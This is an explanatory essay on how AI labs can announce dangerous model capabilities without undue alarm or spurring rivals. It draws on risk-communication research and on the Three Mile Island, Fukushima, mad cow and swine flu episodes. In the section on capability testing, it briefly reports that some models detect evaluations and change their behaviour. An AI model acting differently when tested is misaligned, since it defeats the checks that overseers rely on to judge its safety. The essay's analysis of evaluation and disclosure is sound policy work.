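# How AI labs can disclose dangerous capabilities without causing undue alarm or speeding up rivals

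## What labs disclose, who is listening, and what can go wrong

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic said it would give only selected organisations access to the model, so that they could repair their systems first.

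A capability disclosure is any statement by an AI lab, public or confidential, that one of its models has a dangerous capability. A dangerous capability is one that could cause serious harm if people misused it or if nobody could control it, such as breaking into software or giving a novice working help with a biological weapon. A disclosure gives defenders time to prepare, but it can also frighten people who have no part in the defence, look like advertising, and alert competitors to a rival's lead. Reactor operators, health ministries and nuclear-armed governments faced similar choices about what to disclose decades before AI labs did.

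### How labs look for dangerous capabilities

Much of what makes a model dangerous also makes it useful. The skill that helps a programmer repair a security flaw also helps a criminal exploit it, so a lab has to decide when an ability adds enough harm to matter. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applies five criteria, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible causal path to harm. The harm must be severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also either hurt people immediately or have no feasible remedy. The "net new" criterion matters most for disclosure. A chatbot that recites a chemistry textbook adds little danger, because people could already read the textbook. Researchers call the difference a model makes to what a person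 can do "uplift".

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes how labs test models for dangerous capabilities. In an automated assessment, the model works through questions or tasks and the lab scores the results. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. In a human uplift trial, researchers give some people the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group gets.

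Automated tests cost little to run, but a high score doesn't show whether a novice with the model could finish the work at a bench. Zhang reports that in August 2025 the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on a test of hands-on biological know-how and troubleshooting. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that red-teaming exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely measure what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. Uplift trials do measure that, but they are expensive.

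A bad result is also more informative than a good one. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a model it was already selling, might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. In many disclosures, the lab has likewise not found the danger but cannot rule it out. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This makes a reassuring result even weaker evidence of safety.

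Outsiders can seldom verify what a lab discloses, so readers mostly have to take the lab's word for it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. At the lowest of the three access levels the paper defines, an evaluator can query the model but not look inside it, and knows almost nothing about how the lab built it.

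### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which capability levels trigger which precautions. Zhang describes it as a set of if-then commitments, under which the lab applies safeguards it specified beforehand if test results cross a threshold. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can do AI research at the level of human experts. OpenAI's policy has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place while still developing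 it.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and eleven companies followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on these frameworks. The policies differ a good deal; METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. It is largely unknown whether any lab would keep to these commitments under commercial pressure.

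Anthropic has since narrowed its own promises. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems capable of sabotage, and automated research, but not hacking, so a lab may well warn about a danger for which its framework sets no threshold.

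A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model, describing its tests, abilities and risks. Labs sometimes publish it late or not at all. The AI-policy publication Transformer reported in *We need to know what's happening with AI* that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results. During those weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The article also reported that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained to Transformer that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

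Risk reports are newer than system cards, which concentrate on one model. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some that only its own staff use. Each report gives the company's judgement of how much danger remains after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed before. Competitors can read that analysis too, and it may concern a model they can't otherwise examine. The policy allows redactions for trade secrets, legal duties, personal privacy and details that could help someone cause harm. Anthropic promises to note each redaction and, where it can, explain it briefly.

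### Who reads a disclosure

Once a lab publishes, it cannot choose its readers, and they want different things from the same page.

| Audience | What it can do with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| Defenders, such as software maintainers, hospital security teams and biosecurity specialists | Repair the flaw, tighten access, watch for the attack. They need technical detail, and need it early. |
| Officials | Test the model themselves, alert agencies and companies, write rules, restrict a release. |
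| The public | Install updates, be warier of fraud, press politicians to act. For some dangers there is little else an individual can do. |
| Investors | Treat the danger as proof of a strong product, or as a liability. |
| Rival labs | Check their own models for the same danger and copy the safeguards, or speed up their research. |
| Foreign governments | Strengthen their own defences, fund a competing programme, try to steal the model. |
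| Attackers | Learn what has become possible and, given enough detail, how to do it. |

Fast, detailed disclosure helps the people at the top of this table, but also those at the bottom. Transformer argued that when a lab learns its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and government officials must be told immediately. Few would dispute that, but it doesn't mean the routes belong in a public system card, or that a general reader gains anything from learning of them the same day.

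### How people judge a risk

Risk communication is the study and practice of informing people about dangers so that they can judge those dangers and act. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff observed in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995) that new industries keep discovering that they have a risk problem. Each can repeat its predecessors' learning process or try to start from what they learned, though he warned that learning from others may be difficult in practice.

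In *Risk Communication* (1987), the consultant Peter Sandman defined risk as hazard plus outrage, which became the field's best-known formula. He used "hazard" for what experts mean by risk, roughly the expected number of deaths a year. He used "outrage" for everything else that makes a risk upsetting, such as whether people chose it, whether they control it, whether it falls on them unfairly, and whether the people in charge seem honest. For example, people who choose to ski accept a danger that would anger them if a stranger forced it on them.

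Sandman used a numerical example to show that people judge risk by more than the expected number of deaths. One hazard kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country. Another has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. The expected toll of the second is also 50 deaths a year (0.1 × 5,000 ÷ 10), but people find it far worse. Sandman did not consider this an error, because he counted outrage as part of risk. In *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, Sandman (1994) put the correlation between public concern and actual harm at about 0.2, which means that differences in harm account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in concern.

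Gruetzmacher (2024) criticizes the formula in *Revisiting the Sandman Outrage Model*. He points out that safety professionals use "hazard" for a thing that could do harm, whereas Sandman's "hazard" also includes how much of it reaches people. He also multiplies hazard and outrage. Sandman added them, but admitted in a footnote that the plus sign was a simplification for lay readers. When the terms are multiplied, an outrage close to zero makes perceived risk close to zero too, however many people die. This fits the public response to radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses. Sandman was nearly certain that radon killed more Americans than all the toxic-waste sites on the federal clean-up list, yet millions who worried about toxic waste never tested their homes for it.

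In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic identified two main qualities that make some hazards much more frightening than others. One is dread, which people feel about harms that seem catastrophic, fatal and beyond their control. The other is unfamiliarity, which makes people fear dangers that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood. *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a Nieman Reports list that Slovic reviewed, notes that West Nile virus caused great fear in some areas because it was new and uncertain, while fine-particle air pollution, an old and chronic danger, caused less fear than scientists thought it deserved. Because the factors can work in opposite directions, the list is better at explaining reactions than predicting them. For example, vaccines are man-made, given to children and required by law, all of which raise fear, but some people still judge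 that the benefit outweighs these concerns.

Nearly all of these factors apply strongly to warnings about AI. Few people outside the labs chose the risk or have any control over it, the technology is new, and people dread harms like a pandemic or a failing power grid. A lab should expect a strong reaction even to a careful statement.

How people react to a warning also depends on who gives it. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that people lose trust in those who manage risks much faster than they gain it. He blamed the resulting conflicts on political and technological changes that destroy trust, not on public ignorance. Later surveys about the nuclear and food industries found limits to this asymmetry. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reported evidence that initial trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad, and that established trust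 can persist despite new information. If that holds for AI, how much people trust a lab before it issues a warning matters about as much as the wording.

Individual psychology doesn't fully explain how people react to a danger, because most learn of it at second or third hand. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, compared this to a signal passing through a series of amplifiers. Scientists, agencies, reporters, activists and friends each pass on only some of what they hear and add their own meanings. Heavy coverage, open disagreement between experts, drama and potent symbols tend to strengthen the signal. People then act on what they hear, and their actions have further effects. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of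 the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than a quarter. Signals can also weaken, as with radon.

Kasperson and colleagues offered this as a "fledgling conceptual framework." They denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, but without some such baseline it is hard to say how much anyone has amplified a risk.

### Undue alarm and pursuit

Judging warnings requires some baseline, since otherwise a lab could dismiss any hostile reaction as hysteria. Sandman's work does not justify this. He wrote in *Outrage versus moral panic* that outrage "needn't be disproportionate at all", and in 1987 he advised raising outrage about serious hazards as well as lowering it about modest ones. Undue alarm is therefore narrower than public concern. It means fear out of proportion to the evidence, or fear that leaves people with nothing useful to do.

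A hospital technician who works through the weekend because a lab has warned of a flaw in the hospital's software is rightly alarmed. A voter who reads a system card and writes to a legislator is also rightly alarmed, since political pressure is useful. Alarm is undue when someone empties a bank account because a headline claimed that AI can now rob any bank. It is also undue, and the warning is at fault, when someone understands a danger correctly but receives no efficacy information, which tells people what they can do and that it works.

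A warning should be judged by the evidence the lab had when it gave it. If defenders act on the warning and no attack follows, that does not make it false. Whether alarm is proportionate to the evidence is easier to judge for some dangers than for others. The evidence on software vulnerabilities is now robust, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while for many risks from future capabilities researchers still rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Two reasonable readers of a warning about biological weapons may disagree about how frightened to be without either being unduly alarmed.

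Disclosure can speed up rivals even if it frightens no one. Pursuit is a competitor's decision to speed up its own research after learning of another lab's progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), which models the problem as a formal game between two labs, gives the examples of bringing forward a training run and moving computing power or engineers to an immediate push. In one documented case, unrelated to safety, OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

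A safety warning can speed up rivals even if it contains no technical recipe or test scores. Dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, so a rival that learns of one can infer something about how far the lab has progressed. Ding separates two pressures on that rival. Proof of the hazard makes rushing ahead look riskier, since an accident could hurt every lab, but the hint that a competitor is ahead makes catching up look more valuable. Defenders need to hear about a danger before they can patch against it, but a public warning also reaches rivals, and the evidence that persuades defenders to act may also persuade rivals to hurry.

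## Three Mile Island and Fukushima: conflicting warnings and withheld words

Public warning failed in two well-documented nuclear accidents. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the power company and several agencies gave contradictory accounts, and far more people fled than were advised to leave. In 2011, the operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant had damage estimates that met its own definition of a meltdown, but it avoided the word for two months.

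### Five days at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on Wednesday 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, stopped. A relief valve opened and failed to close, letting cooling water escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply that would have replaced it. About half the core melted, but nobody established this until years later, and the people who spoke to the public that week did not know the state of the reactor.

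The owner, Metropolitan Edison, announced that morning that it had recorded no significant radiation outside the plant and expected none. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, relied on the company when he told reporters that everything was under control. He then learned that instruments had detected radiation beyond the site, and by late afternoon he complained publicly that the company had made the situation sound simpler than it was. On Thursday an inspector from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told reporters that the danger to people off-site was over. A coolant sample that evening showed much worse fuel damage than engineers had assumed.

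On Friday morning a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above a vent stack that was releasing radioactive gas. The figure sounded terrible because a local resident received roughly 100 millirems a year from natural sources, but dose rates on the ground were far lower. Staff at NRC headquarters had just calculated the effect of a leak from a gas tank and got the same number, 1,200, for people at ground level. When they heard the helicopter reading, they took it as confirmation and recommended an evacuation without first checking with the plant.

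Governor Richard Thornburgh hesitated, but a county emergency director had already told radio listeners that an evacuation might be coming. The NRC's chairman then told Thornburgh that no evacuation was necessary, and Thornburgh advised everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. At 12:30 p.m. he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. Meanwhile a Metropolitan Edison vice-president, John Herbein, gave reporters a much lower figure for the release than the one they had already heard, and said he didn't see why the company had to tell them everything it did.

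President Carter sent Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, who arrived that afternoon. Under an arrangement with the White House, only Denton would speak about the reactor's condition, and the governor would speak about protecting the public. The arrangement took a day to work. On Friday evening Walter Cronkite led the CBS news with what he called the "remote but very real possibility" of a meltdown, according to Dickinson College's history of the accident. On Saturday morning Herbein told reporters he thought the crisis was over. Denton contradicted him soon afterwards, and the company stopped holding its own briefings.

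By then the NRC was contradicting itself. Hydrogen had collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel, and engineers at headquarters feared that radiation was splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, which would eventually make the bubble explosive. The Associated Press reported their fear on Saturday evening. In Harrisburg, Denton told reporters there was no immediate danger. He was right, because with so much hydrogen in the water, any oxygen recombined with it almost at once. The NRC's engineers had worked this out by late Sunday afternoon, but the agency did not announce that day that its calculation had been wrong.

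### Who left, and why

The governor's advice to leave applied to about 3,400 people, by later estimates. According to Dickinson College, as many as 140,000 left, roughly forty times that number. Evacuation by people whom officials have not advised to leave is usually called over-evacuation.

Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. Its researchers estimated from interviews that 52 per cent of the people living within 20 miles had left. They also asked which day each person left.

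| Day | What residents heard | Share of those who left |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 28 March | Company reassurance, then Scranton's complaint | 2.4% |
| Thursday 29 March | NRC inspector says the danger is over | 2.4% |
| Friday 30 March | Talk of evacuation, advice to stay indoors, the governor's advice to leave, Cronkite's broadcast | 59.5% |
| Saturday 31 March | Herbein and Denton disagree; explosion story in the evening | 17.0% |
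| Sunday 1 April | Carter visits the plant | 10.5% |
| Monday 2 and Tuesday 3 April | Officials report that the bubble is shrinking | 8.1% |

The bubble scare came too late to explain most of the exodus, although it is the best-remembered part of the week. About four in five of those who left had gone by the end of Saturday, and the explosion story broke only that evening. Cronkite's broadcast can't explain it all either, because the governor had spoken at lunchtime and many of the people who left on Friday had probably gone before the evening news. The sequence of messages on Friday fits the timing better, but the interviews can't separate the effect of the governor's advice from the effect of the confusion before it.

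Part of the gap arose because families tended to stay together. A separate survey for the NRC found that few households split up, so advice to move a three-year-old was in practice advice to the parents and any older children too. The commission's researchers found that 77 per cent of people with a preschool child in the family left, but so did 48 per cent of people without one. Only 13 per cent of the sample had preschool children, so families staying together cannot account for most of the departures.

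Distance mattered less than the governor's five-mile line implied. Within five miles, 62 per cent of people left, compared with 48 per cent of those farther out. A family six miles away had no explanation of why the danger should stop at five, and had heard that same morning that people ten miles away should stay indoors. In the NRC's survey, about nine in ten evacuees said they left because the situation seemed dangerous, and about eight in ten cited confusing information. Roughly three-quarters wanted to avoid getting caught in a forced evacuation, which is a sensible reason to leave early, before the roads fill up.

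An earlier attempt to avoid alarm had made things worse. The Kemeny Commission found evidence that the NRC and its predecessor had given emergency planning a low priority partly because they did not want to raise public concern. The NRC had required reactor owners to plan for releases only within a "low population zone", which at Three Mile Island had a radius of two miles, so local officials had to improvise plans for much larger areas during the accident.

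Spending a few days with relatives was a reasonable response for those who left, given what they could have known on Friday. The radiation that reached them turned out to be small, but the regulator had recommended an evacuation and withdrawn the advice within hours, and nobody could describe the inside of the reactor. The clearer harm was to people's state of mind. The commission's researchers measured demoralisation, the distress of people who are in serious trouble and see no way out. In April, 26 per cent of those interviewed scored as badly as the more demoralised clients of community mental health centres. From May onwards the figure was 15 per cent or less, and the researchers concluded that perhaps one person in ten had suffered severe but short-lived distress because of the accident.

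### Fukushima and the word "meltdown"

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Fuel melted in three reactors. On 12 March a spokesman for Japan's nuclear regulator told reporters that a core meltdown might be under way, and his agency soon had someone else give the briefings.

TEPCO's own figures supported him. On 14 March it told the authorities that, based on a computer simulation, 25 to 55 per cent of the fuel was damaged, according to *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of ‘meltdown’*. The company's manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 per cent of the core. Even the lowest estimate was five times that threshold, so uncertainty about the exact figure was no reason to avoid the word. In public TEPCO spoke of "core damage". It didn't use "meltdown" until May, after another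 simulation showed that the fuel in one reactor had melted almost entirely.

The manual's definition came to light only in February 2016. Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff could have identified a meltdown within three days by following it. TEPCO then commissioned three lawyers to find out why staff had not done so. It announced that the lawyers would also examine how the company came to give misinformation about the accident to a technical committee in Niigata, a prefecture where it owned another nuclear plant.

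The lawyers reported in June 2016 that TEPCO's president in 2011, Masataka Shimizu, had ordered staff not to say "meltdown". According to the South China Morning Post, they found that the company had used "core damage" although it knew the damage was far worse than the phrase meant. The delay broke no law. They also thought it highly likely that the government had put pressure on Shimizu. The Japan Times (2016) traced this to an objection from someone in the government after TEPCO released a photograph of the wrecked building around reactor 1 on 12 March without telling the government first.

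That part of the report rested on weak evidence. Shimizu's memory had faded, and the lawyers inferred that the prime minister's office had given an instruction but did not establish who gave it or what it was. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman in 2011, called the finding preposterous, according to *DPJ leaders deny urging cover-up of Fukushima meltdown*. In December 2017 a second panel, which TEPCO and Niigata prefecture had set up together, contradicted the lawyers and concluded that Shimizu had acted on his own, Kano reported in *TEPCO president gave order not to call 2011 crisis a 'meltdown'*. Shimizu had met the prime minister and Edano on 13 March and received instructions about sharing information, but none about the word "meltdown". He told the panel that the term was vaguely defined and that announcing a meltdown without the government's agreement could cause a panic.

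The second panel's account is better supported because the panel had Shimizu's own explanation. That explanation is poor, since his company had a written, numerical definition of "meltdown". His fear of a panic had some basis. Hurried evacuations can kill, and dozens of elderly patients died during or soon after the evacuation of hospitals and care homes around Fukushima. But on 12 March, two days before TEPCO reported its damage estimates, the government had already ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. Saying "meltdown" would have added little to the danger of that evacuation, and it might have helped people just outside the zone decide whether to go.

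TEPCO was still dealing with the consequences of its euphemism more than six years after the accident. In the company's first response to the lawyers' report, its president, Naomi Hirose, who had not led it at the time of the accident, apologised (TEPCO, 2016). He said that the former leadership had failed to meet the company's present standards of transparency. Niigata would not begin discussing whether to let TEPCO restart its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant until the investigation was complete.

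### Whether the message or the accident destroyed trust

Nobody had asked residents near Three Mile Island about their trust in officials before the accident, so the later surveys had no local baseline. In April 1979, people living within 20 miles leaned strongly towards distrust of federal and state officials and utility companies. In national polls, about half or more of respondents gave trusting answers to most questions, but the questions differed, so the comparison is rough. Local distrust declined only gradually and still prevailed in August, whereas severe demoralisation had fallen much faster.

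The Kemeny researchers also compared mothers of preschool children near the plant with similar mothers in Wilkes-Barre, a Pennsylvania city much farther away. Both groups could follow the contradictions on television, but the mothers near the plant were significantly more distrustful. This suggests that contradictory information damages trust more when people have to act on it. However, the mothers near the plant had also lived through the accident, which could itself explain some of their distrust.

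National surveys measured trust in Japan before and after the accident. *The improvised expert*, a study of a nuclear workshop held in Fukushima, cites a 2012 report by the public relations firm Edelman that found dramatic falls in trust in government, business, the media and non-governmental organisations. Trust in the government fell by about half in a year. The ban on the word "meltdown" cannot have caused this directly, because the public did not learn of it until 2016. TEPCO's belated admission in May 2011 may have contributed, but Reuters was already reporting a loss of public trust within days of the accident. The earthquake, the tsunami and the government's handling of both also affected the survey answers.

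Later research has not filled the gap. In *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage*, Zabirova, Matsunaga and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,558 former residents of three towns near the Fukushima plant about official information on a storage site for contaminated waste. The site exists only because of the accident, so no one could have measured trust in that information beforehand. Bad communication plausibly deepened and prolonged distrust in both countries, but an accident that forces people from their homes would have reduced trust in the authorities even if every statement had been accurate.

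### Early openness and the single spokesman

Neither accident fully supports the lesson crisis managers usually draw, that officials should be open early and speak with one voice. At Three Mile Island, Metropolitan Edison's early statements and the NRC's early evacuation recommendation were both wrong. The company and the NRC would have done better to announce what they had measured, where, and what they still didn't know. At Fukushima, the regulator's spokesman raised the possibility of a meltdown early and lost his role.

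Denton is the standard example of a good single spokesman. Departures fell after he arrived, but most of the people inclined to leave had already gone, and the reactor was becoming more stable. On Friday morning, he had been among the NRC officials in Washington who supported the mistaken evacuation recommendation. He gave better information a day later because he was at the plant and could question the engineers there. He also did not work for the company whose reactor had failed, which gave people a reason to believe him when he said there was no immediate danger.

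A single official source can be worse than several when it is wrong. If the NRC had spoken only through its headquarters that Saturday, the public would have heard about an explosion that could not happen, and nobody in Harrisburg would have denied it. In Japan, Shimizu wanted a consensus with the prime minister's office before anyone said "meltdown", and the effort to reach one kept a correct description from the public. A single spokesman is useful for instructions, because people cannot both stay indoors and leave. For facts, it is safer to let several competent people examine the evidence and to publish their disagreements, even though this will sometimes confuse people.

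### What a lab can take from a reactor accident

The most direct lesson is that a lab should use the term it chose in advance, however alarming it sounds, if every plausible reading of its test results lies above the threshold for that term. A lab's safety framework defines such terms, as TEPCO's manual did for "meltdown", and OpenAI's "High" is one example. Unlike TEPCO's, many labs' definitions are already public, so outsiders can notice when a lab uses a softer phrase, provided they can also see the test results.

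A lab that reports how often its model breaks into a computer should also report whether the safeguards were on, how well defended the target was and how much expert help the model received. Without those conditions, readers may misjudge the danger, as officials did when they took the 1,200-millirem reading from the top of the stack for one at ground level. A lab that later finds a mistake in an alarming result should announce the mistake as prominently as the result, which the NRC failed to do on the Sunday.

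Finding someone to play Denton's part is harder. That person would have to work outside the lab and know the model well enough to contradict the lab, and outside evaluators seldom get that much access. Anyone with a detector can check the radiation nearby during a reactor accident, but the public has no similar way to check an unreleased model.

A reactor accident also has a place and a duration. Thornburgh could limit his advice to a five-mile radius, though he explained it badly, and he withdrew it within two weeks. Distance doesn't protect anyone from a model that finds software flaws, so a lab has to direct its advice to people according to their work, such as those who maintain a hospital's network, and tell everyone else plainly whether they need to do anything. The lab also can't promise an end date, because the capability remains after the flaws are repaired and other developers may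 reproduce it.

The other difference is that disclosing a dangerous AI capability can spur rivals to pursue it. A frank warning about Metropolitan Edison's reactor carried no such risk, because no utility wanted to reproduce the accident. A lab that announces a dangerous capability also announces a technical success, so its position is closer to that of a government revealing a new weapon.

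## Mad cow disease, swine flu and vaccines: what public health learned about warnings

Health authorities warn the public far more often than reactor operators do, and researchers have tested many of their messages in controlled experiments. Two national failures show what can go wrong. British ministers assured the public for years that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that it had probably given people a fatal brain disease. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an influenza pandemic that never came. Whether the government played the danger down, as in Britain, or played it up, as in America, the public heard a simpler account than the evidence supported.

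### Britain and "safe" beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. It became an epidemic in Britain because cattle feed contained recycled animal remains. Scientists at first expected BSE to behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that is not known to infect people. As a precaution, the government still ordered slaughterhouses to keep the cattle parts most likely to carry infection out of human food.

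The judge Lord Phillips later led the BSE Inquiry, a public inquiry into how the government had handled the disease. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concluded that the government did not lie. The government believed the risk to people was remote and was "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry called the resulting campaign of reassurance a mistake.

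On the evidence of the time, beef was safe if slaughterhouses removed the suspect parts. The main fault was that some official statements, as the BSE Inquiry found, left out this condition. People therefore concluded that BSE could not infect humans at all. In 1990, for example, a cat developed a similar brain disease, which suggested that BSE might cross between species in a way that scrapie did not. Sir Donald Acheson, the government's chief medical officer, responded that beef was safe. The Telegraph quoted the inquiry's criticism that he "avoided addressing" the worry about the cat and did not explain that his assurance depended on the precautions. Stephen Dorrell, a later health secretary, went further and said there was "no conceivable risk". On the day the inquiry reported, he admitted that this had been a mistake, according to the BBC's *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000).

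The reassurance also weakened the precautions it depended on. The government had not told the people enforcing them that BSE might endanger humans, and the inquiry found that enforcement was less rigorous because so many people believed the disease was harmless to people. An inspector who thinks a disease affects only cattle has little reason to hold up a busy slaughterhouse over a badly trimmed carcass.

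On 20 March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably passed to people, in whom it caused variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. Most of the victims were young. The agriculture minister told Parliament that the disease had killed 86 people by February 2001 (Hansard, 2001). The inquiry concluded that the public felt betrayed and had lost confidence in government statements about risk. As at Fukushima, it is hard to separate anger about the reassurances from horror at the deaths, but the inquiry judged that the earlier impression of safety was a significant factor in the public's reaction.

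The government let new findings that cast doubt on the comparison with scrapie reach the public as they appeared, but nobody told the public that human infection now looked more likely. An AI lab could make the same mistake by publishing worrying test results deep in a system card without announcing that its judgement of the danger had changed.

### The swine flu pandemic that never came

In early 1976 a young recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three other men had caught a virus normally found only in pigs. It resembled the strain that experts blamed for the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Few people under 50 would have had any immunity to it. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had been infected. By March, however, investigators had found no human-to-human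 spread anywhere else in the world.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next health secretary, uses files and interviews to reconstruct what followed. On 10 March, the CDC's vaccine advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most privately put the chance at 2 to 20 per cent, but none gave a figure at the meeting. They recalled these odds after the pandemic had failed to appear, so hindsight may have lowered them. But the written record shows how quickly the wording became more certain as the warning moved up through the government.

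| Date in 1976 | Who | How they described the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | CDC's advisers, privately | A pandemic has perhaps a 2 to 20 per cent chance |
| 13 March | David Sencer, CDC director, in a memo to his superiors | "A strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | David Mathews, health secretary, in a note to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans" |
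| 24 March | President Gerald Ford, in public | "A very real possibility" of an epidemic, of unknown severity |

Mathews had merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. If each had a 2 per cent chance, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500. He then doubled the 1918 death toll to allow for population growth. Ford's public statement was more careful than Mathews's private note, but Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

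Sencer had also combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to 200 million people. Manufacturers needed an answer within about two weeks so that they could buy the eggs in which they grew the vaccine, but the government did not have to decide that month whether to vaccinate anyone. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but the committee never answered him.

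The lack of an answer mattered in July, when no new cases had appeared for months and most specialists thought the danger was receding. Ford asked whether anything had changed, and the assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a probability described only as "unknown" cannot be lowered. An estimate of 10 per cent in March could have fallen to 2 per cent by July, which would have given Ford a reason to reconsider.

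Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after receiving injections at the same clinic. Nine states suspended their programmes, and reporters began counting deaths across the country. A CDC official explained only after that that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died on any given day, so some would inevitably die just after a vaccination. The agency had foreseen such coincidences but had not prepared the public for them because it feared that fewer people would get vaccinated.

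The vaccine turned out to have a rare side effect. In November, doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and occasionally death. Early data suggested that vaccination raised the risk elevenfold, although only to about 1 in 105,000. With no sign of a pandemic, even that risk was too high, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people.

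Neustadt and Fineberg found the clearest damage among people who dealt with the CDC professionally. Journalists had regarded it as almost the last federal agency above suspicion, and one told them the agency had "lost its innocence". Sencer lost his job. When the government proposed a modest influenza programme for elderly and chronically ill people in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". The effect on the general public seemed small, though Neustadt and Fineberg admitted nobody had good information about it. After the Pittsburgh scare, weekly vaccinations rose from 2.4 million to 6.4 million a month later, as more states got their programmes running.

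Their remedy was to start making the vaccine at once but hold back the injections until an event everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a specified size. With a public trigger, the government could have prepared for the worst without telling people to expect it.

### What happens when officials admit doubt

Officials often conceal uncertainty because they expect that admitting it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this fear. Participants read short news-style texts on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw a single figure, for example 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher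 or lower".

The pooled results below are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What the text added to the figure | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence admitting uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range did almost no harm to trust in the source, while the sentence did more. In another experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw different versions of a story about unemployment. Giving the range did not measurably reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust either, but readers hardly noticed that it signalled doubt. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics,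 on public trust*, found a similar result with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range slightly lowered trust in the number and left trust in the source unchanged.
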